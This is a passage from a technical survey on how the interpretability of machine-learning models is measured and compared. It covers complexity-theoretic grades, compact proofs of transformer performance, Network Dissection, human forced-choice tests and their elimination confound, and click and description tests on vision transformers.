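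Simulation scores used as model-level measures depend on both the model and how it is shown, since the scores changed here while the predictions stayed the same. A simulation test also cannot replace a test of whether people notice errors, because people simulated the clear two-input model best but were worse at noticing errors with it than with its opaque counterpart. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly and can only vary factors such as the number of inputs and observe how people's behavior changes. They tested lay people with one kind of model and one task, and expect that other users or domains might give different results.

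### The cost of computing an explanation

Theoretical computer scientists have tried to compare different kinds of models without using human readers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) treat an explanation as the answer to a precisely stated question about a model and measure how much computation the answer requires. If answering a question inherently takes more computation for one class of models than for another, they call the first class less interpretable with respect to that question.

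They studied three classes of models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Free binary decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to merge again. A perceptron is a linear rule with a threshold, like the points rule above. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with at least one layer of neurons between input and output, here with the ReLU function. Two of their questions concern things a rejected applicant might want to know.

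- *Minimum change required*: given a model, an input and a number k, can one reverse the decision by changing at most k of the input's values?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: given a model, an input and a number k, is there a set of at most k of the input's values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are?

A perceptron with three inputs shows how both work. Suppose the bank gives 3 points for a steady job and 2 for savings, subtracts 2 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant with a job, savings and no missed payment has 5 points and gets the loan.

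1. Work out how much each fact contributes to the approval. Losing the job would cost 3 points, losing the savings 2, and gaining a missed payment 2.
2. For the minimum change, reverse the most important facts first. Without the job the applicant has 2 points and the bank rejects the loan, so the minimum change is one.
3. For the sufficient reason, keep the most important facts and assume the worst about the rest. With the job but no savings and a missed payment, the total is 1 point, so the job alone is not sufficient.
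4. Add the next fact. With a job and savings, even someone with a missed payment has 3 points and gets the loan. The minimum sufficient reason therefore has two facts.

This procedure works for a perceptron with any number of inputs because each fact contributes the same amount regardless of the others. The problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. In a multilayer network, the effect of savings may depend on the job and the payment history, so no single ranking of the facts will work.

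For such a network, finding the minimum change is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed change checks it quickly, but no known method always finds a small enough change in polynomial time, and most experts believe none exists. Finding the minimum sufficient reason is harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is difficult. If 50 inputs are left open, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to fill them in, and the answer is wrong if any of them changes the network's output. Such problems belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ.

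Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the approach from single decisions to whole models. They looked for the smallest set of inputs that settles every applicant's case, so that the remaining inputs never affect the model's decision. The table combines results from both papers. In a coNP-complete problem, the counterpart of an NP-complete one, a counterexample is quick to check but the absence of one is not. #P is the corresponding class for counting problems.

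| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason, one decision | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason, whole model | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the open inputs lead to approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

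For single decisions, the first two rows support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters. They proved that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in their sense than networks with 36, under a standard type of assumption and a restriction on the precision of the weights. Their approach puts different kinds of models on the same scale, which counting nodes or coefficients does not.

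On this scale, though, the order of trees and perceptrons depends on the question. A sufficient reason is easy to find in a tree, because the answers along an applicant's path always form one. But a smaller one may exist, and finding the smallest may mean searching through a huge number of combinations.

Linear models also lose their advantage over networks when the question concerns the whole model. If all points in a long points rule are whole numbers, a fact worth one point can change a decision only if some combination of the other facts totals exactly one point below the threshold. Finding such a combination is a classic hard problem. Trees become easier to analyze when the question concerns the whole model. Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one minimal set of inputs that settles all cases, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. Two papers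 from 2025, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* and *Additive Models Explained*, apply the same kind of analysis to combinations of models and to models that add up a separate function of each input.

These results are little help to a bank that wants to compare its own tree with its own network, because they describe how the work grows in the worst case over an entire class of models. Every decision tree gets the same grade, whether it has seven nodes or seven million. A network with three binary inputs gets the same grade as any other multilayer network, although anyone could answer all the questions in the table for it by trying the eight possible input combinations.

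The classes can also be too coarse. Perceptrons and multilayer networks tie in the last row, but Barceló and colleagues show that one can efficiently approximate the count for a perceptron and, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer network. A computer can also quickly find the smallest sufficient reason in a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, even if that reason contains 4,000 facts and is too long to help an applicant. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they present their work as a test of whether a formal notion agrees with common beliefs about interpretability.

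### The length of a proof

Complexity results grade classes of models, but a related idea applies to a single trained network. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without trying it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding by the length of such a proof, approximated by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it, and by the accuracy it guarantees. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

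Each of the 151 small transformers in the study had one layer with a single attention head and was trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random starting point. On average, they were right for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

The researchers inspected the weights and found that all the models use the same method. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that receives the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The direct path carries the last number in the list past the attention head and has little effect on the answer.

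A proof can use this description to treat the components separately. Suppose that copying gives the correct answer a lead of at least 5 points over every other answer, whichever number is the largest, and that the direct path can change this lead by at most 2 points, whichever number comes last. The correct answer then always leads by at least 3 points. Proving this takes 64 checks for each component, whereas checking every pair of numbers would take 4,096.

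The saving weakens the proof's guarantee, because the proof must assume that the least favourable values always occur together. If the lead from copying were only 1 point for some number, the proof would have to count every list with that number as its maximum as a possible error, even if the unfavourable shift never occurred in those lists. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts of the model with the most damaging values possible.

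They wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths, and the table shows the averages for four of them. The last column gives their estimate of how much of the model a proof leaves unexplained, counted in free parameters one would still have to fill in by observation.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
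| Treat the components separately, then check all combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full description and check only pairs | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

A modest amount of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The proofs in the last two rows have the same length and start from the same description of the model, so the gap between them comes entirely from how skillfully the researchers turned that description into a proof.

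Most of this work evaluates explanations, but one analysis compares models. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, which is nearly but not exactly true of each model. Gross and colleagues kept the proof strategy fixed and found higher guarantees for the models that fit this assumption more closely. For one group of strategies, how closely the models fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. So at equal proof length, the simple account describes some of the 151 models better than others, even though they have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy.

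Networks of different designs would be harder to compare, because researchers would have to write a new proof for each, and a poor guarantee might only mean that they had missed a better proof. In the transformers above, they could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step. The operation count also grows with the size of the model and the number of possible inputs, so a smaller model may have a shorter proof without being easier to understand.

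Errors that follow no known pattern are another obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing each matrix with a simplified version causes only a small error in practice. But a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and the resulting upper bound was so many orders of magnitude larger than the actual error that the guarantee was worthless.

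Later work has extended the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a model's mechanism, however it was produced, because more accurate and simpler accounts yield better proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) addresses the need to write each proof by hand.

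A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The 2026 paper gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof of the model's performance. The method bounds the error in each layer based on the error in the layer before. If each layer can triple the incoming error and the crosscoder's description of that layer adds 0.1, the bound rises from 0.1 in the first layer to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 in the next three. For the full models in the study, the final bounds were too loose to guarantee anything, although the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers.

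Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once, because the proof handles them one at a time. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total input a neuron received from features. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. The share rose to 60% while the crosscoder reproduced the activations almost as well as before, and to 92% with a 25% larger reconstruction error. The language model was the same throughout, so the original 30% was partly a property of the crosscoder.

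## Neurons in vision networks: concept matching and forced-choice tests

Image classifiers with millions of weights are too large to run by hand and far larger than the networks covered by the proofs in the previous section, so researchers have compared them by scoring individual neurons and then counting or averaging the results. Until 2024 they relied mainly on two kinds of test. In the first, a program checks whether a neuron responds to something that people have labelled in photographs. In the second, people look at example images and predict which of two new photographs activates the neuron more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can pass some trials of the second test without knowing what the neuron responds to, and that this shortcut helped more with one of the two models tested than with the other.

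Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network slides its filter across the image, so its output is a map of activations, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) defined interpretability as alignment with concepts that people have named. They merged several collections of labelled images into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a photograph of a living room comes with a mask showing where the lamp is. The method scores a layer in six steps.

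1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled (the intersection) and the pixels that are marked, labelled or both (the union). Add up each count over all images with labels of that category, then divide the first total by the second.
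5. If the highest ratio is above 0.04, call the neuron a detector for that concept.
6. Count the different concepts for which the layer has at least one detector.

Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels in the whole collection, lamps cover 3,000, and 500 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 500 = 3,500 pixels, so the ratio, known as intersection over union, is 500/3,500 = 0.14. Tables cover 8,000 pixels and the neuron marks 100 of them, so the ratio for tables is 100/8,900 = 0.01. The neuron is a lamp detector. If two more neurons in the layer also detect lamps and a fourth detects dogs, the layer has two unique detectors.

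A neuron that marked 0.5% of the pixels at random would score below 0.005 for any concept, so the cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance. The exact value is arbitrary, but Bau and colleagues report that other values changed the number of detectors without changing the ranking of the networks.

Network Dissection compared networks by their last convolutional layers. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which suggested that deeper architectures are more interpretable. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects worth detecting. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by adding colour to grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting weights had similar counts,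 so the measure is reliable in that respect.

The number of unique detectors also depends on how many neurons a layer has. Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons and simplified the layers after it. The new network had many more unique detectors, although its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, made no significant difference. Since a wider layer has more chances to match a concept, some of the differences between architectures may come from width.

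To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online raters 15 images for each neuron, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The table covers the neurons of one AlexNet for which people had already found a convincing description.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons that people could interpret | Raters accepted the human description | Raters accepted the program's label |
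|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program did best in the last layer, where many neurons respond to objects. In the first layer, Broden's colours and textures gave good labels for only a minority of the neurons that people could interpret. Sometimes the program and the human described the same pattern differently, for example as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, confirms that the labels describe lower layers and textures less well. Comparing networks only by their last layer was therefore sensible, but the ranking applies only to that layer.

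### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues also tested how much the number of unique detectors depends on the basis. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a change that the next layer can undo. The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

This result supports studying neurons, since they match human concepts far better than random directions do. It also means two networks with identical outputs can differ fivefold in their scores. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is separate from accuracy and needs its own measurement. A low count is also ambiguous when comparing architectures, because the network may lack recognisable concepts or may store them along directions other than its neurons.

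Batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training by rescaling activations, significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. If they are right, the concepts may still be present, and searching other directions might recover them.

### What the count leaves out

Network Dissection can only match neurons to concepts labelled in its dataset, Broden. A neuron that responds to a pattern any person would recognise scores badly if Broden has no label for that pattern, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Detectors for very common concepts also score badly, because a neuron marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. Even a perfect detector for a colour that covers 20% of pixels could score at most 0.5/20 = 0.025, which is below the cut-off.

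The method is also designed for convolutional layers, whose activation maps researchers can lay over an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Researchers could arrange these numbers into maps too, but the residual stream has no special axes, so the count of neurons that match concepts would be arbitrary there.

A more basic objection is that a neuron can match a concept without being understandable. Suppose the lamp neuron's marked pixels included only 160 lamp pixels instead of 500. The ratio would be 160/3,840 = 0.042, so the neuron would still count as a lamp detector, although 84% of the area it marks contains no lamp. A neuron that responds to lamps and three unrelated things can also count as a lamp detector, just like one that responds only to lamps. Colin and colleagues criticise the method for treating alignment with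 concepts as if it were interpretability.

### Asking people to predict a neuron's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, avoided a fixed vocabulary by testing people. In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine images that activate a neuron very strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it very weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant chooses the one that activates the neuron strongly. This is called a forced-choice test because participants must pick an answer even when they have no idea, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

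The test's original purpose was to compare explanation methods on a single network, GoogLeNet. One method shows people real photographs, and the other, feature visualisation, shows them synthetic images that an algorithm has adjusted until they activate the neuron strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, or 0.84 and 0.64 after correction for chance. Without example images they were correct close to 50% of the time, so the two new photographs alone were not enough to identify the answer. Correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

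In a second experiment with 23 participants, people with experience of neural networks did no better than lay people. The number of examples mattered more than expertise. With a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was only 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. Adding weakly activating images tended to help, especially with photographs.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this to compare nine networks, keeping the explanation method fixed. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and others on 400 million images collected from the web. The nine included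 two vision transformers and a ResNet-50 that had been trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images.

Zimmermann and colleagues selected 84 neurons from each network, each time picking a random layer and then a random neuron from it. Thirty people judged each neuron, and each participant completed 40 trials. The researchers excluded anyone who failed easy control questions or answered implausibly fast or slowly.

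People's accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine models, and most differences between the models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no relationship to how well people could predict their neurons' responses from photographs. There had been two reasons to expect larger models to do better. Models that learn from more data make decisions more like those of people, so they might rely on more familiar features. Larger models also have more neurons and might need less superposition.

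Zimmermann and colleagues found synthetic images less helpful than photographs for every network on which they tested both. They did not use synthetic images for the transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to produce such images for that architecture. A model-level measure built on these feature visualisations would therefore have had to exclude transformers or test them with a different tool.

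The 80% accuracy also depends on how easy the trials are. The two new photographs normally come from the extremes of the neuron's activations. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Neurons that were easy to predict in the original test were not always easy to predict in the harder one. Participants had apparently learned what activates a neuron most strongly, but much less about how it responds to other images.

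Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes features line up with single neurons. They also note that a better explanation method might produce higher scores, so the scores are only lower bounds. Larger networks did not have more predictable neurons under two popular explanation methods, but they might still have clearer features along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

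### Replacing the participants with a program

The nine-model experiment cost about $12,000, and the researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons in the same way would cost another $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports an early attempt to avoid this expense by having a program solve the same trials using LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. The program agreed with people on the early layers of a ResNet-50 but was less accurate for later ones.

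Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure, DreamSim, whose developers had tuned it to match people's judgments about which images look alike. Their program compares each of the two new photographs with both sets of examples. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and the images in set E. Write q⁺ for the strongly activating photograph and q⁻ for the weakly activating one, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the corresponding examples. The program calculates

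D⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

D⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

probability of a correct choice = σ(α(D⁺ − D⁻))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, and α controls how steeply that probability rises with the difference D⁺ − D⁻. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, so D⁺ = 0.3. The other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so D⁻ = −0.1. With α = 5, the result is σ(5 × 0.4) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. The neuron's machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

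Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose α using 5% of the neurons that people had judged in the 2023 experiment, then compared the machine scores with people's accuracy. For individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80. Only about 30 people had judged each neuron, so noise in the human data would have limited even a very good predictor to a correlation of about 0.82.

The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison has 14 points for nine models because two of the models appear in several settings, presumably the harder versions of the test. If so, any program that does worse on hard trials than on easy ones would produce some of this correlation. Replacing DreamSim with LPIPS also gives 0.98 for models but only about 0.5 for individual neurons, so the model averages can't be used to distinguish a good substitute for human participants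 from a mediocre one.

A further experiment tested the program's predictions on neurons that no participant had seen. The researchers picked the 42 neurons with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. People were most accurate on the high-scoring neurons, less accurate on randomly chosen ones, and least accurate on the low-scoring ones. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with the machine scores. This is good evidence that the program predicts human performance on the forced-choice test, but it doesn't show what the test measures.

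The program takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for an average model, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could apply it to 835 models with more than 70 million neurons in total. They estimate that the same study with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The best neurons scored about 0.95 in nearly all models, so the differences came mostly from the worst ones. In the models with the widest spread of scores, a separate group of neurons scored only slightly above 0.5. Two models with the same average may therefore be hard to understand for different reasons, because one may have many mediocre neurons and the other a few incomprehensible ones.

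Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5, whereas the smaller study in 2023 had found no relationship for photographs. Similarly, when a ResNet-50 was trained, its score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Deeper layers generally scored higher, apart from a dip early in the network and another near the end. Wider layers also scored higher, which fits the idea that they need less superposition, though width may be correlated with other differences.

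GoogLeNet ranked first among 835 models but third of four in Network Dissection, behind ResNet and VGG. Counting distinct labelled concepts in one layer and predicting extreme responses across most layers apparently measure different things. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces another set of computed scores, including "clarity", which measures how easily one can see what a neuron's example images have in common. Vision transformers usually did worse on these scores, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, whereas in the 835-model study more accurate models tended to score lower.

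### People score above chance without useful examples

A weakness of the forced-choice test is that participants can choose correctly without knowing what the neuron responds to. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel explain that participants can either recognise the pattern in the strongly activating examples, or recognise a pattern in the weakly activating examples and choose the photograph that lacks it. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating images show corn, so a participant who sees corn in one of the new photographs can pick the other.

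To find out how much this matters, Colin and colleagues reran the test on two models from the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weak examples but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show little or nothing about what activates the neuron. If the test only measured recognition of the neuron's pattern, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

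| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Accuracy in the 2023 experiment | 83% | 80% |

Both baselines are significantly above 50%, but ResNet-50's is higher. Comparing the original scores directly is therefore unfair, because elimination raises ResNet-50's score more. Colin and colleagues express each score relative to its own baseline and conclude that the order reverses. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23.0 points for ResNet-50 (83 − 60.0) and 26.4 points for ViT-B/32 (80 − 53.6).

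The reversal depends on using subtraction, though. A perfect score would be 40 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 46.4 points above it for ViT-B/32, so even if people understood every neuron in both models, the transformer would win. The usual correction for chance divides the gain by the room left above the baseline:

ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 57.5%

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

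On this calculation the models are nearly tied, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead.

The right correction depends on how often the same trial can be solved both by elimination and by recognising the neuron's pattern. Suppose participants either work out the answer or guess, and guesses are right half the time. An accuracy of 60.0% with uninformative examples then means that participants solved 20% of the ResNet-50 trials by elimination, since 20% plus half of the remaining 80% is 60%. For ViT-B/32, it is 7.2%. By the same reasoning, participants in the original experiment solved 66% of the ResNet-50 trials and 60% of the ViT-B/32 trials by one method or the other. The table shows how many they could have solved by recognising the pattern, under three assumptions.

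| Assumption about the trials that elimination solves | Equivalent correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could not have solved any of them by recognising the pattern | Subtract the baseline, then double the result | 46.0% | 52.8% |
| People recognise the pattern in them as often as in other trials | Divide by the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| People could have solved all of them by recognising the pattern | Use 50% as the baseline for both | 66.0% | 60.0% |

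The transformer leads under the first assumption, the models tie under the second, and ResNet-50 leads under the third. The control experiment does not show which assumption is closest to the truth, because it measures how often elimination works but not whether it works on the same trials as recognition.

Sampling error makes the ranking still less certain. Even if we treat the 2023 scores as exact, carrying the baselines' confidence intervals through the second correction puts ResNet-50 between 55.3% and 59.4% and ViT-B/32 between 54.6% and 58.9%. The 2023 scores have sampling error too. In a pilot for that experiment, the scores of a model's neurons had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 neurons per model, this implies a margin of roughly 3 points on either side of each average, as large as the original gap between the two models.

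Someone who knows that corn leaves a neuron inactive can use that knowledge to predict the neuron's response to a new image. If interpretability just means predicting which of two extreme images activates a neuron, this kind of elimination is a legitimate skill and the original scores need no correction. But researchers usually want to know what a neuron represents, and "not corn" is a poor answer. For that purpose, Colin and colleagues are right to treat elimination as a confound, even though their correction does not establish a new order.

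The machine score has the same problem, because its formula rewards elimination. Suppose the strongly activating photograph is equally similar to both sets of examples, so D⁺ = 0, while the weakly activating one closely resembles the weak examples, so D⁻ = −0.4. With α = 5 the program gets 0.88, as in the earlier example, although it has found nothing that the strongly activating images share. An untrained ResNet-50 also scores above chance, apparently because many of its neurons respond to colour.

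The averages of the 835 models span only about 11 points, and the human baselines of the two models in the control experiment already differ by 6.4 points. Differences in how well elimination works could therefore explain much of the ranking. Researchers could check this with little effort by giving the program the same uninformative examples and calculating a baseline for every model, though they would still have to decide how to correct the scores. Colin and colleagues instead dropped the forced choice and the neuron basis, and asked people to point to or describe features found with sparse autoencoders.

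## Six vision transformers compared by pointing and describing

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, set out to compare models instead of methods. They argue that whether people can understand a model "can only be measured, not inferred". Someone who understands what a feature responds to should be able to find it in a new photograph and say what it is, so they test both abilities. In the first task, people click on the part of an image where they expect the feature to fire. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words. Unlike the forced-choice test, neither task offers a wrong alternative that people could eliminate.

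The study covers six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained broadly so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All four are about the size of ViT-B, so ViT-B is the natural baseline for them.

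### Finding comparable features

For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last internal representation. Each autoencoder has 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S) and uses 38 of them to describe each image patch.

The researchers used a shared set of photographs to choose the features, because a random sample from each dictionary might compare one model's important features with another's trivial ones. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 559 broader ones and picked one photograph from each. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of each model and estimated how much each of the model's features contributed to the classifier's prediction for each photograph. The test used the top three features per photograph, which makes 1,677 trials per model.

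This gives the features a comparable role even though the dictionaries have nothing in common. But the researchers discarded any feature active on more than 10% of patches, so a model's most diffuse features do not count against it. The same feature could also qualify for several photographs. ViT-B's trials use 1,305 different features and CLIP's only 545, so each CLIP feature counts about three times on average.

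Colin and colleagues chose to test more features rather than run more trials per feature, based on a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons. They calculated the average score from all the responses, then repeatedly recalculated it from parts of the data to see how far the results fell from the full average.

| Data kept | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their responses | 0.029 |
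| 30 neurons, all their responses | 0.014 |
| 60 neurons, all their responses | 0.006 |
| 80 neurons, one image and one trial each | 0.038 |
| 80 neurons, one image and three trials each | 0.028 |
| 80 neurons, ten images and one trial each | 0.008 |

They concluded that the number of features matters more. But their table seems to favour measuring each neuron carefully, because dropping 50 of the 80 neurons did less damage than cutting every neuron to three trials. The figure for 60 neurons is also too favourable, since 60 of the 80 neurons will resemble the full 80 whatever the rest of the model is like.

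There is a better argument for the same design. If N responses are spread evenly over n randomly chosen features, the sampling variance of the model's average is roughly

B/n + W/N

where B is the variance between features and W is the variance between responses to the same feature. The budget fixes N, so only a larger n can reduce the error further. With 1,200 responses, testing 1,200 features once each makes the first term ten times smaller than testing 120 features ten times each, and leaves the second term unchanged.

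### Scoring a click

Participants in both tasks see the same explanation of a feature. It consists of a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, along with a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps are made with RISE, the method that hides random parts of an image. In the click task, participants then see a new photograph and click once. The score is based on comparing the clicked spot with the new photograph's heatmap, which participants do not see.

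1. Smooth the heatmap slightly, so that a near miss by a few pixels does not matter.
2. Find p, the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel.
3. Find m, the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average.
4. If p is below m, the score is 0.5 × p/m. Otherwise it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

For example, suppose a feature responds to dogs' snouts, and 70% of the pixels in a photograph are at or below the heatmap's average (m = 0.70). A click on the edge of the snout with p = 0.91 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85, and a click on the grass with p = 0.35 scores 0.25. If the heatmap were more concentrated, with m = 0.90, the click with p = 0.91 would be barely above average and would score only 0.55, whereas its raw percentile would be the same in both cases.

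A score of 0.5 is what a participant would get by clicking on a pixel of average value, not by guessing at random, though Colin and colleagues call it the chance level. Clicks at random positions average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.40 for the first heatmap and 0.30 for the second. A random guesser would therefore do worst on the models with the most concentrated features. Correcting for this would favour those models, which already had the highest scores.

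More worryingly, people who don't understand a feature might click on the main object. The instructions warned participants that the feature might be elsewhere, but these features were selected for their importance in classifying photographs, so many probably do fire on the main object. This strategy could work better for some models than for others, just as elimination did in the forced-choice test. The obvious control is to show people the explanation of a different feature and see where they click. Colin and colleagues ran a control of this kind on the older test but report none for their own test.

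### Scoring a description

The second task measures "semanticity" with two scores. One, plausibility, is meant to show whether a description fits the images. An encoder, here CLIP, turns text and images into lists of numbers. The score is the average cosine similarity between the description and nine image crops, each taken around the peak of a heatmap. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of the wrong feature averaged 0.19.

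The crops matter because a description can fit a photograph without identifying the feature. For a feature that responds to a stingray's eyes, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 on whole photographs. On crops, the more specific description scores 0.290 and the vaguer one 0.261.

Agreement measures whether different people describe the same feature in similar ways. It is the average cosine similarity between their descriptions, computed with a text encoder. Because agreement requires several descriptions per feature, the researchers used only about 300 features from each model, spread evenly across the range of click scores. They collected roughly 900 descriptions per model. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

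### The supervised baseline comes first

The researchers recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks and finished in a normal time. They analysed about 13,400 responses. The table gives medians for the three scores and averages for confidence. The click score, which the researchers call localizability, is multiplied by 100.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
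|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
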